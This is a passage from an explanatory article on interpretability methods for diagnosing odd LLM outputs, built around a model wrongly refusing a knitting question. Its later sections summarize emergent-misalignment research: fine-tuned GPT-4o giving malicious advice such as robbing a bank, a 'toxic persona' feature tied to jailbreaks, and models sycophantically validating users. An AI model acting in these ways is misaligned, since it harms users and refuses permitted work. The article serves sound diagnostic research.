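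In the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B that *NeuronScope* examined, neurons had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 labels each, compared with about 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Neurons probably have fewer distinct meanings than labels. For example, one neuron has separate labels for "#" at the start of a Python comment, the beginning of a comment line, and unfinished code, which could easily describe the same passages. The neurons were also the 200 most frequently active in each layer, so they may have more meanings than most.

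Rewriting the labels raised scores by about 0.05 in Llama and by up to 0.10 in the other models. These gains are relative to the same labels before rewriting, so they don't show how much the splitting helps. *NeuronScope* also uses only passages with high activations, so it can separate several meanings that activate a neuron strongly but will miss a meaning that appears only at moderate activations.

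### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds the counterexamples into the measurement. The method starts from a concept and gives every neuron a score for it. Wilam applied it to OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code, with elements of the Python language as the concepts. For the `for` loop, a program generated three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains `for` loops. Everything else, such as variable names, indentation and nearby statements, varies at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files.
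- Set B contains the word "for" outside its role as a loop. It may be in a comment, in a quoted string, inside a longer name, or in a different grammatical construction. The surrounding code should resemble that of set A.
- Set C is ordinary Python code, generated without regard to loops.

In sets A and B, Wilam records each neuron's activation x at the word "for". Set C gives the neuron's ordinary mean μ₀ and its ordinary spread σ₀, the standard deviation. Each activation then becomes

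z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

and the neuron's score is

score = (mean of z over set A) − (mean of z over set B)

Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 3.2 on set A and 1.2 on set B, and on ordinary code a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5. Its standardized means are 4.4 and 0.4, and its score is the difference, 4. The ordinary mean cancels out, so the score simplifies to (3.2 − 1.2) / 0.5. The neuron's mean activation is four ordinary spreads higher for the loop than for the word alone.

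If the mean on set B were 3.0, the neuron would still be 4.4 spreads above normal on loops, but its score would be (3.2 − 3.0) / 0.5 = 0.4. It would be responding to the word "for", and a comparison with ordinary code alone would not reveal this. The score would also be 0.4 if the means were 3.2 and 1.2 but the ordinary spread were 5, because a difference of 2 is small compared with that spread.

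A neuron's ordinary level depends on where in a text it is measured. Wilam therefore computes μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token types (such as keywords and identifiers) and five parts of the prompt. The ordinary mean cancels only if the A and B readings come from the same kinds of position. Using coarser divisions changed which neurons scored highest, and the new sets typically overlapped the original ones by 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 means identical sets.

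The scores of all 147,456 neurons make up the concept's profile. To measure its noise, Wilam generates sets A and B a second time with the same basic loop structures but new names and surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is

d = √(2 × (1 − cosine of the two profiles))

which serves as the noise unit. The median cosine was 0.986, which corresponds to a d of about 0.17. A profile from another checkpoint or another set of prompts has to differ by clearly more than d before the difference means anything. Because both draws use the same loop structures, d leaves out the noise from choosing different ones. Wilam estimates that separately by resampling the structures.

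An investigator can compare a single neuron's scores from the two draws. Scores of 4.0 and 3.8 would support the label, while 4.0 and 0.9 would suggest that the high score was due to chance in which prompts were drawn.

Two null tests check whether the procedure produces a profile where there should be none:

- The scrambled test mixes the prompts from sets A and B at random and computes a profile from the mixed groups.
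- The split-half test compares two halves of the same set, which both contain the concept or both lack it.

Wilam repeats each test many times and interprets the real profile only if its overall size exceeds the 95th percentile of the null profiles. All 31 Python elements that Wilam tested passed both tests. The real profile was typically 10.7 times the threshold in the scrambled test and 12.8 times in the split-half test.

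Even with these controls, the high-scoring neurons did not correspond neatly to a word or its grammatical role alone. Wilam took the top 5% of neurons for each of two uses of `for`, in loops and in comprehensions (a compact way of building a list). The two sets overlapped by about 0.25, compared with 0.05 by chance and 0.87 for a repeat draw of the loop prompts. The sets for loops with an indented `for` and loops with an unindented `for`, which are different tokens in the model, overlapped by 0.49.

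A neuron can also score high for "for loops" without that being the right label. Neurons that scored high for one Python element tended to score high for many others, and the method tests only the concepts on its list. To label a neuron, an investigator has to compare its scores across many concepts.

All of this evidence comes from Python and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts with a median of 55 tokens. Even in this setting, some confounds remained. For eight compound statements, including `for` and `if`, sets A and B contained different mixes of nearby statements. Lengthening the prompt affected about half of the neurons for `for` and `with`, compared with a typical 2.4% across Python elements. Changing how often the surrounding features occurred moved a typical profile by 2.3 noise units, so the result depends on what the investigator counts as ordinary code.

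Everyday language would be even harder, because no grammar defines when a text is about computer security. For the word "injection", set A could contain sentences about database attacks and set B sentences about vaccines. An investigator would need such pairs for many words and have to match the rest of the text by hand or with another model.

### Labels from untrained networks

If a method finds convincing meanings in an untrained network, finding them in a trained model is not enough to show what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without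 correcting for chance.

The paper produces the same effect with a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, several of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for the number of comparisons would remove these correlations, but it does not help with probes. In an experiment with 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. A random network still preserves information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" reveal a good deal about its sentiment.

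To make this comparison formal, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs the same analysis on B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

When all 20 random networks score lower than the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Some probes passed this test. Probes for parts of speech scored higher than the random networks in BERT's middle layers, and probes for the location of places did so in the last layers of a Pythia model, one of a family of open models made for research.

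Automatic labels can score about as well for an untrained model as for a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Llama-3.1-70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. Labels from the random and trained models scored about the same at the larger sizes, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

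A control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector scored near chance, which may explain why random networks can otherwise score well. Even a random network normally starts from the same vector each time a word appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a label such as "the word 'football'" will accurately predict when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A high score for a label that names a word is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned. An abstract label is more informative if it is also accurate on texts that do not share a word.

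Calibrated profiles separate trained from untrained networks much better, perhaps because subtracting set B removes most of what the word alone contributes. In OpenCoder-1.5B, the average cosine similarity between profiles from the two draws was about 0.98 after training and 0.71 with random weights. The top 5% of neurons from the two draws overlapped by 0.84 at the first training checkpoint and by 0.28 in the untrained model.

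The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. A feature's label can be accurate even if another SAE doesn't learn that feature, but a diagnosis based on one feature is more convincing if a second SAE learns it too.

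### Counterexamples to try

For a neuron labeled "computer security", an investigator could try the following before trusting the label:

- Use the same words with other meanings, such as an injection at a clinic, a port full of ships or a virus in a school. If the neuron is just as active, it probably responds to the words.
- Describe the concept without its usual words, as in a story about a thief who talks a receptionist into letting him use her computer.
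- Keep the format and change the subject, with chess notation, part numbers or chemical formulas.
- Take security texts from a textbook, a novel, a news report and another language. A neuron that responds only to forum posts may be tracking their style.
- Place the same sentence on its own and after 200 tokens of unrelated text, to check for effects of length and position.
- Try neighboring subjects, such as ordinary programming, burglary and military secrets. The label may be too narrow.
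- List 20 things the label covers, including less obvious ones such as phishing, encryption and stolen badges, and count how many activate the neuron.
- Find texts that activate the neuron to about the same level as the unexpected output did, and check whether the label fits them. It may fit only the peak.
- Collect texts from several sources that activate the neuron but are not about security, and look for what they share.
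- Repeat the labeling with the positive and negative examples shuffled, and if possible on a copy of the model with random weights. If the resulting labels score just as well, the original score is no reason to trust the label.

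## Deciding whether off-topic activity is abnormal

Suppose the label "computer security" has passed its checks, and the neuron's activation on "k2tog" is 5. Whether that is abnormal depends on how often the neuron reaches 5 on the kinds of text and token that the investigator chooses as a baseline. Two reasonable baselines can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Scaling by a neuron's own extremes

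Neurons differ in scale, so a list sorted by raw activation mostly shows which neurons tend to have large values. One remedy is to divide each activation by a level that the neuron rarely exceeds:

normalized activation = activation / level exceeded on one token in 100,000

If the security neuron's level is 8, dividing its activation of 5 by that level gives 0.63. A Bible neuron with an activation of 1.2 and a level of 1 scores 1.2, so its activity is more unusual even though its activation is smaller. Negative activations need a separate level, taken from the negative end of the neuron's range.

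Values above 1 occur on fewer than one token in 100,000 by definition, but values below 1 are harder to interpret. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve around zero, a value of 0.5 or more occurs on about one token in 60. If they have a long tail, in which doubling the activation makes it four times rarer, the same value occurs on one token in 25,000. It is therefore worth recording how rare an activation is as well as the ratio.

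These levels depend on the sample of text used to set them. *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to Transluce's labeling code, gives an example command that samples a million passages of 95 tokens. Choi and colleagues explain that every passage starts with the same 30 tokens, the standard opening of a Llama chat. That leaves about 65 million varied tokens, and a neuron exceeds its one-in-100,000 level on about 650 of them. The command keeps only the top 100 passages for labeling, so a neuron can pass its extreme level and still be less active than it was on any passage used to label it.

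The shared opening can also distort the levels. A neuron has the same activations on those 30 tokens in every passage, because the model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. If the neuron peaks on one of them, that peak makes up one in 95 of its readings and becomes its "extreme" level, so its other activations look low by comparison. Leaving the opening out of the calculation avoids this.

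Low activations can also be informative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares neurons' activations across seven languages. Some neurons have positive activations in one language and negative activations in the rest, which is the pattern a simple search is designed to find. Others show the reverse, and some have the same sign in all seven languages, with one language differing only in the size of the activation. If a neuron's activation is usually around 3 and drops to 0.5 on Chinese, a search for high values will miss it. The investigator therefore needs to know the neuron's usual activation on the expected kind of text, as well as which values are extreme for that neuron.

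### Comparing tokens in the same position

Some activity depends on a token's position rather than its meaning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the first token of a text, whatever it is, produces massive activations in the middle layers of nearly every model the paper examines. Periods and newlines can also produce them. If a neuron peaks on the first token of the knitting question, its activity there should therefore be compared with its activity on other first tokens.

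SAE features can track position too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features whose activation follows the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. On a 2,000-token prompt, a feature that tracks distance from the start of the text may activate far outside its range in 95-token passages, for reasons unrelated to the subject. Wilam's calibrated profiles avoid this by using a separate baseline for each kind of position.

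Discarding all activity on punctuation and line breaks would be a mistake, because some of it reflects planning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers could change the last word by steering these features, but only at the line break. The activity was off-topic, since nothing in the text so far was about rabbits, but it was how the model planned its rhyme. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

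### Comparing matched prompts

A neuron's usual activation on web text is weak evidence of its usual activation on knitting abbreviations. The most direct baseline for the refused question is a set of similar questions that have the same format, length and density of abbreviations, but that the model answers.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why comparison prompts should be closely matched. They grouped prompts by task, answer and number of tokens, and studied how features' activations varied with the model's output within each group. When they pooled the groups for a task, differences between groups typically accounted for most of the apparent relationship between activations and output. An investigator who compares a long refused prompt with short answered ones could easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of refusal.

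Close matching leaves few prompts for comparison. The groups Guo and colleagues used for evaluation had at most eleven. If the security neuron is more active on the refused pattern than on all eleven matched ones, that would still happen by chance one time in 12. A million general passages are enough to establish a one-in-100,000 level, but those passages aren't closely matched to the prompt. It makes sense to use the general levels to find candidates and the matched prompts to judge them.

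Matched prompts that lead to different outputs will also differ in neuron activity for that reason alone. Toward the end of the refused prompt, some neurons will be more active because the model is already preparing a refusal, and their activity does little to explain why it refuses. Differences at the abbreviations are more informative because they come earlier.

The same prompt sometimes produces both good and bad responses, because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used such pairs to study two fine-tuned OpenAI models, one trained to give inaccurate health information and one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs from the first model and 148 from the second. Within a pair, the activations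 on the prompt are identical, so they cannot explain why only one response was bad. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimated how much each feature's activity, relative to its average over a large set of prompts, favored the bad response over the good one.

Researchers selected features both by attribution and by how much the features' activations differed between each misaligned model and a normal one. Among the top 100 features from each method, fewer of those chosen by activation difference changed the model's behavior when steered. Unusual activity is a reason to test a feature, but that activity may have had no effect on the output.

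### How Monitor flags unexpected concepts

Hundreds of neurons may pass whatever threshold an investigator chooses, and reading all their labels is slow. Transluce's Monitor includes a tool called the AI linter, after the programs that scan computer code for likely mistakes. It condenses a list of neurons into a few concepts:

1. A language model shortens each neuron's label to its main idea.
2. An embedding model converts each shortened label into a vector, so that labels with similar meanings get similar vectors.
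3. A clustering algorithm groups labels whose vectors are close together, with a threshold of 0.6.
4. A language model rates how coherent each cluster is, on a scale from 1 to 7.
5. Monitor displays only the clusters that have at least three neurons and a coherence score of 3 or better.

For the knitting question, the screen might show one cluster of neurons for passwords, software flaws and network intrusion, and another for wool, sewing and clothing. None of the steps compares a cluster with the prompt, so the user has to decide that the security cluster is off-topic. That is easy for knitting, but much harder for contract law or enzyme chemistry if the user doesn't know the subject.

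The user also has to judge whether the labels are right. The coherence score measures only how well the labels agree with one another, and they can agree because they share a mistake. For example, three neurons that respond to dense notation but are all mislabeled as security neurons will get a high coherence score.

The tool requires three neurons to form a cluster, which hides some real signals. If a single neuron for explosives were responsible for the refusal, it would never appear as a cluster. Choi and colleagues report that the tool "sometimes fails to surface informative clusters", so seeing no clusters is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened. They suggest letting users guide the tool toward the concepts they want to explore.

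### How many clusters appear by chance

An activation level that a neuron reaches on only one token in 100,000 can still be normal, because Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. If each neuron reaches that level by chance at that rate, about 4.6 neurons will do so on each token, on average, and a 20-token question will produce about 92 such activations.

Requiring several neurons from the same concept removes most of them, but not all. Suppose that the neurons divide equally among 250 concepts, so that each concept has 0.4% of them, or about 1,835 neurons. The expected number of chance events for one concept is then 92 × 0.004 ≈ 0.37. If the events are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and

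P(three or more) = 1 − e^(−0.37) × (1 + 0.37 + 0.37² / 2) ≈ 0.6%

With 250 concepts to check, the investigator should expect one or two false clusters in a 20-token prompt. This number depends heavily on the details of the search. On a 100-token prompt, the probability for each concept rises to 28%, which gives about 70 false clusters. Checking the negative end of each neuron's range as well as the positive end raises the 20-token figure to about ten. These numbers are illustrative and are not a measured error rate for Monitor, whose clusters vary in size and do not come from a fixed list.

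Correlation between neurons makes chance clusters even more common. Neurons with similar labels tend to be active on the same tokens, so when one passes its level, others are likely to pass theirs. Three neurons that always pass their levels together provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case where a concept's neurons always did so in groups of three, the probability of a false cluster in 20 tokens would be about 12% instead of 0.6%.

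The Bonferroni correction, the standard adjustment for running many tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) illustrates why this is needed: 100 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 yield about five false positives. Testing 458,752 neurons on 20 tokens would lower the threshold to about one in 180 million. A sample of 65 million varied tokens is too small to establish the activation level that corresponds to this threshold for a given neuron.

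Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied this kind of correction to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text. For each of four hospital prediction tasks, they searched all neuron-diagnosis pairs for the one with the best combination of strength and selectivity. After correction, only two of the four selected pairs were statistically significant. In one of the other two, the neuron had the strongest association with transport accidents of all 2,304 neurons in the model, but the corrected p-value was 1.00. Some neuron has to rank first for every diagnosis, even if no neuron represents that diagnosis.

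A less strict approach accepts a limited share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested whether 512 highly active SAE features in a small Pythia model were connected with the sentiment of film reviews. He generated an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that had the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with sentiment. He then trained a classifier on the features and their copies, and kept the features that clearly mattered more to the classifier's output than their copies did. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 of the 512 features qualified, so about 13 of those could be false.

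Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious, but a feature that fails to qualify isn't necessarily irrelevant. The method used 4,096 labeled sentences, so it can't diagnose a single prompt. But with hundreds of refused and answered questions, it would be a good way to account for correlated features.

### Four reasons for off-topic activity

If the activity is real, there are four main reasons why a neuron labeled "computer security" might be active on a knitting pattern. The label may be wrong, for example because the neuron responds to dense notation. The neuron may have a second meaning, such as textiles, that is unrelated to security. The model may use the neuron for a computation that both subjects need, such as expanding abbreviations. Or the model may have learned a shortcut, and represents the pattern as security material. Three observations help to separate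 them:

| Reason | Neuron on a security essay without code | Other security neurons on the pattern | Effect of resetting the neuron on patterns the model answers well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Inactive | Mostly inactive | Uninformative |
| Second meaning | Active | Mostly inactive | Uninformative |
| Shared computation | Active | Some active | Answers get worse |
| Learned shortcut | Active | Many active | Answers stay the same or improve |

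A neuron's label can be too narrow, and so mislead, even if text on the labeled topic activates the neuron. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found one feature that contributed more than any other to bad responses in both of their models. GPT-5 described the web passages that most activated this feature as political argument and public commentary. With that label, the feature would look off-topic in a conversation about health. But it also promoted words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and increasing its activation made the models' writing provocative and aggressive. A label about inflammatory rhetoric would fit both the passages and the bad responses.

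When one neuron is active and others for the same concept are not, the simplest explanation is that the neuron has a second meaning. If the model had connected knitting with security, other security neurons should have been active too. Choi and colleagues mention Bible neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, including when Llama compared 9.8 with 9.11, and suggest superposition as a possible cause. *NeuronScope*'s separate labels can help identify a neuron's second meaning.

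Shared computation is the hardest to tell apart from a learned shortcut, because both can be present on every knitting pattern, including those the model answers correctly. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are presumably as active on correct calendar answers as on wrong ones, and the correct answers depend on them. A shortcut may also be active on patterns the model answers, but too weakly to cause a refusal. Resetting the neuron on those patterns distinguishes the two, since the answers should get worse only if the model was using the neuron to produce them.

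These observations can be misleading. Several neurons may share the same wrong label, which would make a labeling mistake look like a shortcut. Other neurons can compensate when the investigator resets one, so a useful neuron may appear to do nothing. A neuron can also have a second meaning and take part in a shortcut at the same time.

### Hindsight

When an output is strange, almost any concept can look like an explanation. An investigator who finds security neurons active on the knitting pattern the model refused will notice that "k2tog" resembles code. If the search had found weapons neurons, the needles would have seemed to explain them. Surgery neurons would have fitted the word "stitches", and neurons for secret messages would have fitted the abbreviations. None of these explanations is absurd, and each would have seemed obvious after the fact.

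*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the risk of finding a spurious explanation grows with the number of explanations available to the method. Naming concepts before looking at the neurons keeps that number small. For the knitting question, the investigator might list wool, clothing, counting and instructions as expected concepts, and security, programming and encryption as suspects. In the calculation above, checking three suspects has about a 2% chance of producing a false cluster, while checking 250 concepts produces one or two on a typical prompt.

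Lindsey and colleagues took a similar precaution at a later stage. They labeled their features and sorted them into groups before measuring the effects of changing them, so the results could not influence the labels. Their choice of cases was still selective. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the cases they published as "undoubtedly a biased sample".

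An investigator should also run the same search, with the same thresholds, on prompts that the model answered correctly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why. It tests a method that describes in words how fine-tuning has changed a model's activations, using a set of models that each have a different word for the method to discover. The method did unusually well on the models for "book" and "song". But for one version of the Qwen model, 40% of its descriptions of the models for other words also mentioned "book", so its success on "book" came partly from a general tendency to mention books.

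The same could be true of security neurons. If a security cluster appears on 90% of refused knitting questions and 40% of answered ones, finding it on a refused question raises the odds of a connection by a factor of only 2.25. If it appears on 2% of answered ones, the factor is 45.

Answered prompts can also correct for a search that was not limited to named concepts. The investigator compares the strongest cluster of any kind on the refused prompt with the strongest on each of, for example, 20 answered prompts. If the refused prompt has the strongest of all 21, the probability of that by chance is 1/21, as in the comparison with 20 random networks. Because the search is equally broad on every prompt, this comparison accounts for the number of concepts and for correlated neurons without any assumption about either. It requires answered prompts that closely match the refused one and a measure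 of strength chosen beforehand.

The thresholds need the same care. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends choosing neurons and settings on one part of the data, scoring them on another, and comparing the scores with those for shuffled or made-up concepts. Here, a made-up concept could be a random set of 1,835 neurons. If random sets produce clusters as often as "computer security" does, the security cluster is not abnormal.

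A concept that nobody named beforehand can still be worth pursuing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. If weapons neurons are active on the refused pattern, the investigator can add weapons to the list of suspected concepts and check whether those neurons are also active on other refused patterns, which were not used to form the hypothesis.

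## Testing whether the neurons helped cause the output

To test whether the security neuron contributed to the refusal, an investigator can change its activation, run the model again and see whether the refusal becomes less likely. Doing this for every neuron on a 20-token question would take more than nine million runs. Attribution estimates all of these effects from one run and its gradients, so the investigator can use it to choose a few neurons to test directly.

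### Estimating effects with attribution

Let L(a) be the natural logarithm of the output's probability when a neuron's activation at one token is a. The gradient g is the slope of L at the neuron's actual activation. If L were a straight line, setting the activation to zero would give

L(0) = L(a) − a × g

The attribution is the predicted difference:

attribution = a × g ≈ L(a) − L(0)

Suppose the activation is 3.0, the gradient is 0.2 and the refusal's probability is 0.60. The attribution is 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6, so removing the neuron should lower the log-probability by 0.6. This would multiply the probability by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, reducing it to about 0.33. A neuron with an activation of −3.0 and a gradient of −0.2 has the same attribution, but a search limited to positive activations would miss it.

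A neuron with a large gradient and an activation of zero has an attribution of zero. Raising its activation would make the refusal more likely, but it contributed nothing on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend gradients for choosing what to steer and attribution for finding what produced an output.

Investigators often want to know the effect of returning the neuron to its usual activation b rather than to zero. The estimate is then (a − b) × g. If b is 2.0 in the example, the attribution drops to 0.2 and the predicted probability is 0.49. For a long output, L is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Defining L as the log-probability of the refusal minus that of a good answer can be more useful, because it leaves out neurons that make both more likely.

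The estimate can be badly wrong when the response is saturated, meaning that the output barely changes near the current activation but would change a lot further away. Suppose the refusal's probability depends on the neuron like this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4a − 6)))

At an activation of 3, the refusal is almost certain (p = 0.998), so the gradient of its log-probability is only about 0.01. The attribution is 0.03, which predicts that p would still be 0.97 without the neuron, but it would actually be 0.002.

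Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual activation. In this example, ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 3 give an average gradient of 2.0 and an attribution of 6.0, which is the true fall in log-probability. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used ten points in Pythia-70M and found that the simple estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

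RelP, the more accurate method that Arora and colleagues used, also needs only one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. It treats the network's nonlinear functions as linear for the prompt in question. For example, SiLU(x) is x multiplied by 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and RelP holds the second factor at its current value when computing gradients.

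A good estimate doesn't guarantee the best choice of neurons. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed SAE features from Gemma-2-9B to reduce its demographic biases. Removing features chosen by attribution worked better against race and gender stereotypes about professions, while removing features chosen by correlation worked better against bias about education. It makes sense to test candidates chosen by each method.

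### Changing the activation

Researchers have ablated Bible neurons in Llama and features for single languages in other models, but "ablation" covers several different changes. Suppose the security neuron has an activation of 5 on "k2tog" and usually has 0.8 on knitting abbreviations:

| Method | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the refusal depends on the neuron being active at all |
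| Mean ablation | 0.8 | Whether it depends on the neuron being more active than usual |
| Resampling | Its value on another knitting question, chosen at random | The same, but with a value that really occurred |
| Steering | Any chosen value, such as 10 or −5 | Whether the neuron can change the output |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation is usually 3, setting it to zero is itself abnormal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that this can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, which can disrupt the output even if the neuron is irrelevant to it.

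*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on a given prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean ablation, with the average taken from matched prompts, is the better test of a diagnosis based on abnormal activity, because that diagnosis is about the deviation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each token position and describes a version that uses whichever constant least harms the model's predictions.

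The choice of ablation doesn't always matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both kinds to units that respond to grammar. In five models, their effects were almost perfectly correlated because the units' average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.54.

Steering can push a neuron far outside its normal range. Arora and colleagues multiplied activations by factors between −4 and 4, and chose which factor's results to display for each group of neurons. A factor of −4 turns an activation of 3 into −12, which the neuron may never reach on real text. Strong steering is therefore good evidence of what a neuron can promote, but weaker evidence of what it did on a particular prompt.

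Whatever the method, the effect means little without something to compare it with. Four controls are useful:

- Change the same number of random neurons in the same layers. In the grammar study, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by an average of 7.88%, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%. Most of the effect came from disturbing the model at all. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) had a much clearer result in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing five attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention blocks, lowered performance on school mathematics by about 41%, compared with 6% for five random heads.
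- Change neurons for an unrelated concept, such as gardening, that were about as active as the security neurons. Random neurons are often nearly inactive, so resetting them may change too little to be a fair comparison.
- Make the same change on prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers get worse, the neurons are also doing useful work.
- Choose the neurons and the strength of the change on one set of refused questions, and measure the effect on another. With enough neurons and strengths to choose from, something will turn almost any single refusal into an answer.

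### A persona feature behind malicious answers

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used steering to investigate a change in a model's character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

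To find its cause, they compared GPT-4o before and after training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts unrelated to the training subject and measured 2.1 million SAE features in the middle layer. They kept the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most.
2. They raised each of these features in the original GPT-4o, all at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
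3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.
4. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects, and found that lowering these features in the misaligned models reduced misaligned answers.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, especially those asking the model to play a character without limits. The feature's peak activation was higher on a random prompt of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. Raising the feature's activation made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

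The feature may also explain why narrow training had such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues increased its activation in the original model, the model became better at predicting the text of every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all of the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice would therefore favor activating the persona, which then affects answers on every subject.

The limit on incoherence mattered because garbled text can be mistaken for misalignment. Some models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data, including harmless data, also scored as misaligned. Their answers were often rambling, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. Their scores had a different cause, so a diagnosis of one misaligned model may not fit another.

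Wang and colleagues describe their study as a fairly easy case. They already knew about the bad behavior, could reproduce it at will, and had a version of the model from just before a short period of training. Someone trying to explain a single strange answer from a chatbot usually has none of these advantages.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on bad medical advice made features for villains, sarcasm and manipulation more active. Setting ten of these features to zero in one layer of each model greatly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

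The replication included a useful control, a model trained on good medical advice. In Llama, the ten features rose in that model too, though by less, so comparing the misaligned model only with the original would have overstated the effect of the bad advice. The replication also screened features with multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that a feature that merely favored the letter A could score well.

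OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examines the features in GPT-4o that fell during bad-advice training. Raising one of them, the "assistant persona" feature, reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. But lowering many of the features with this restoring effect did little to make the original model misaligned. Showing that raising a feature corrects a behavior therefore does not show that losing the feature was enough to cause it.

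### Attribution against activation change

Wang and colleagues chose their candidates by how much activation had changed, so they could have missed features that mattered without rising much. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution study tested an alternative that needs only the misaligned model. For each of their pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt, the difference in a feature's attribution is

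(a − b) × (g_bad − g_good)

where b is the feature's average over many prompts and the two gradients are for the log-probabilities of the two responses. Suppose a feature is 2.0 above its average, and its gradients are 0.15 for the bad response and −0.05 for the good one. The difference is 2.0 × 0.20 = 0.40, which means that the feature's extra activity favored the bad response over the good one by an estimated 0.40 in log-probability.

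They averaged this difference over all tokens in each prompt and all pairs, 35 for the health model and 148 for the validation model. To compare the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by activation change, they lowered each feature in the misaligned model, raised it in a normal one, and had GPT-5 grade the new responses.

Features chosen by attribution changed the behavior more often than those chosen by activation change, and their average effect was larger both toward the bad behavior and away from it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation change to do even worse after broader training, which alters many features unrelated to the behavior being studied.

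The feature for inflammatory rhetoric, labeled "provocative", had the highest attribution in both models. Raising it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. But these increases came from raising the feature in models that had been behaving normally, so they measure how strong its effect can be, not how much it contributed to the original bad responses.

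### Removing a planted shortcut

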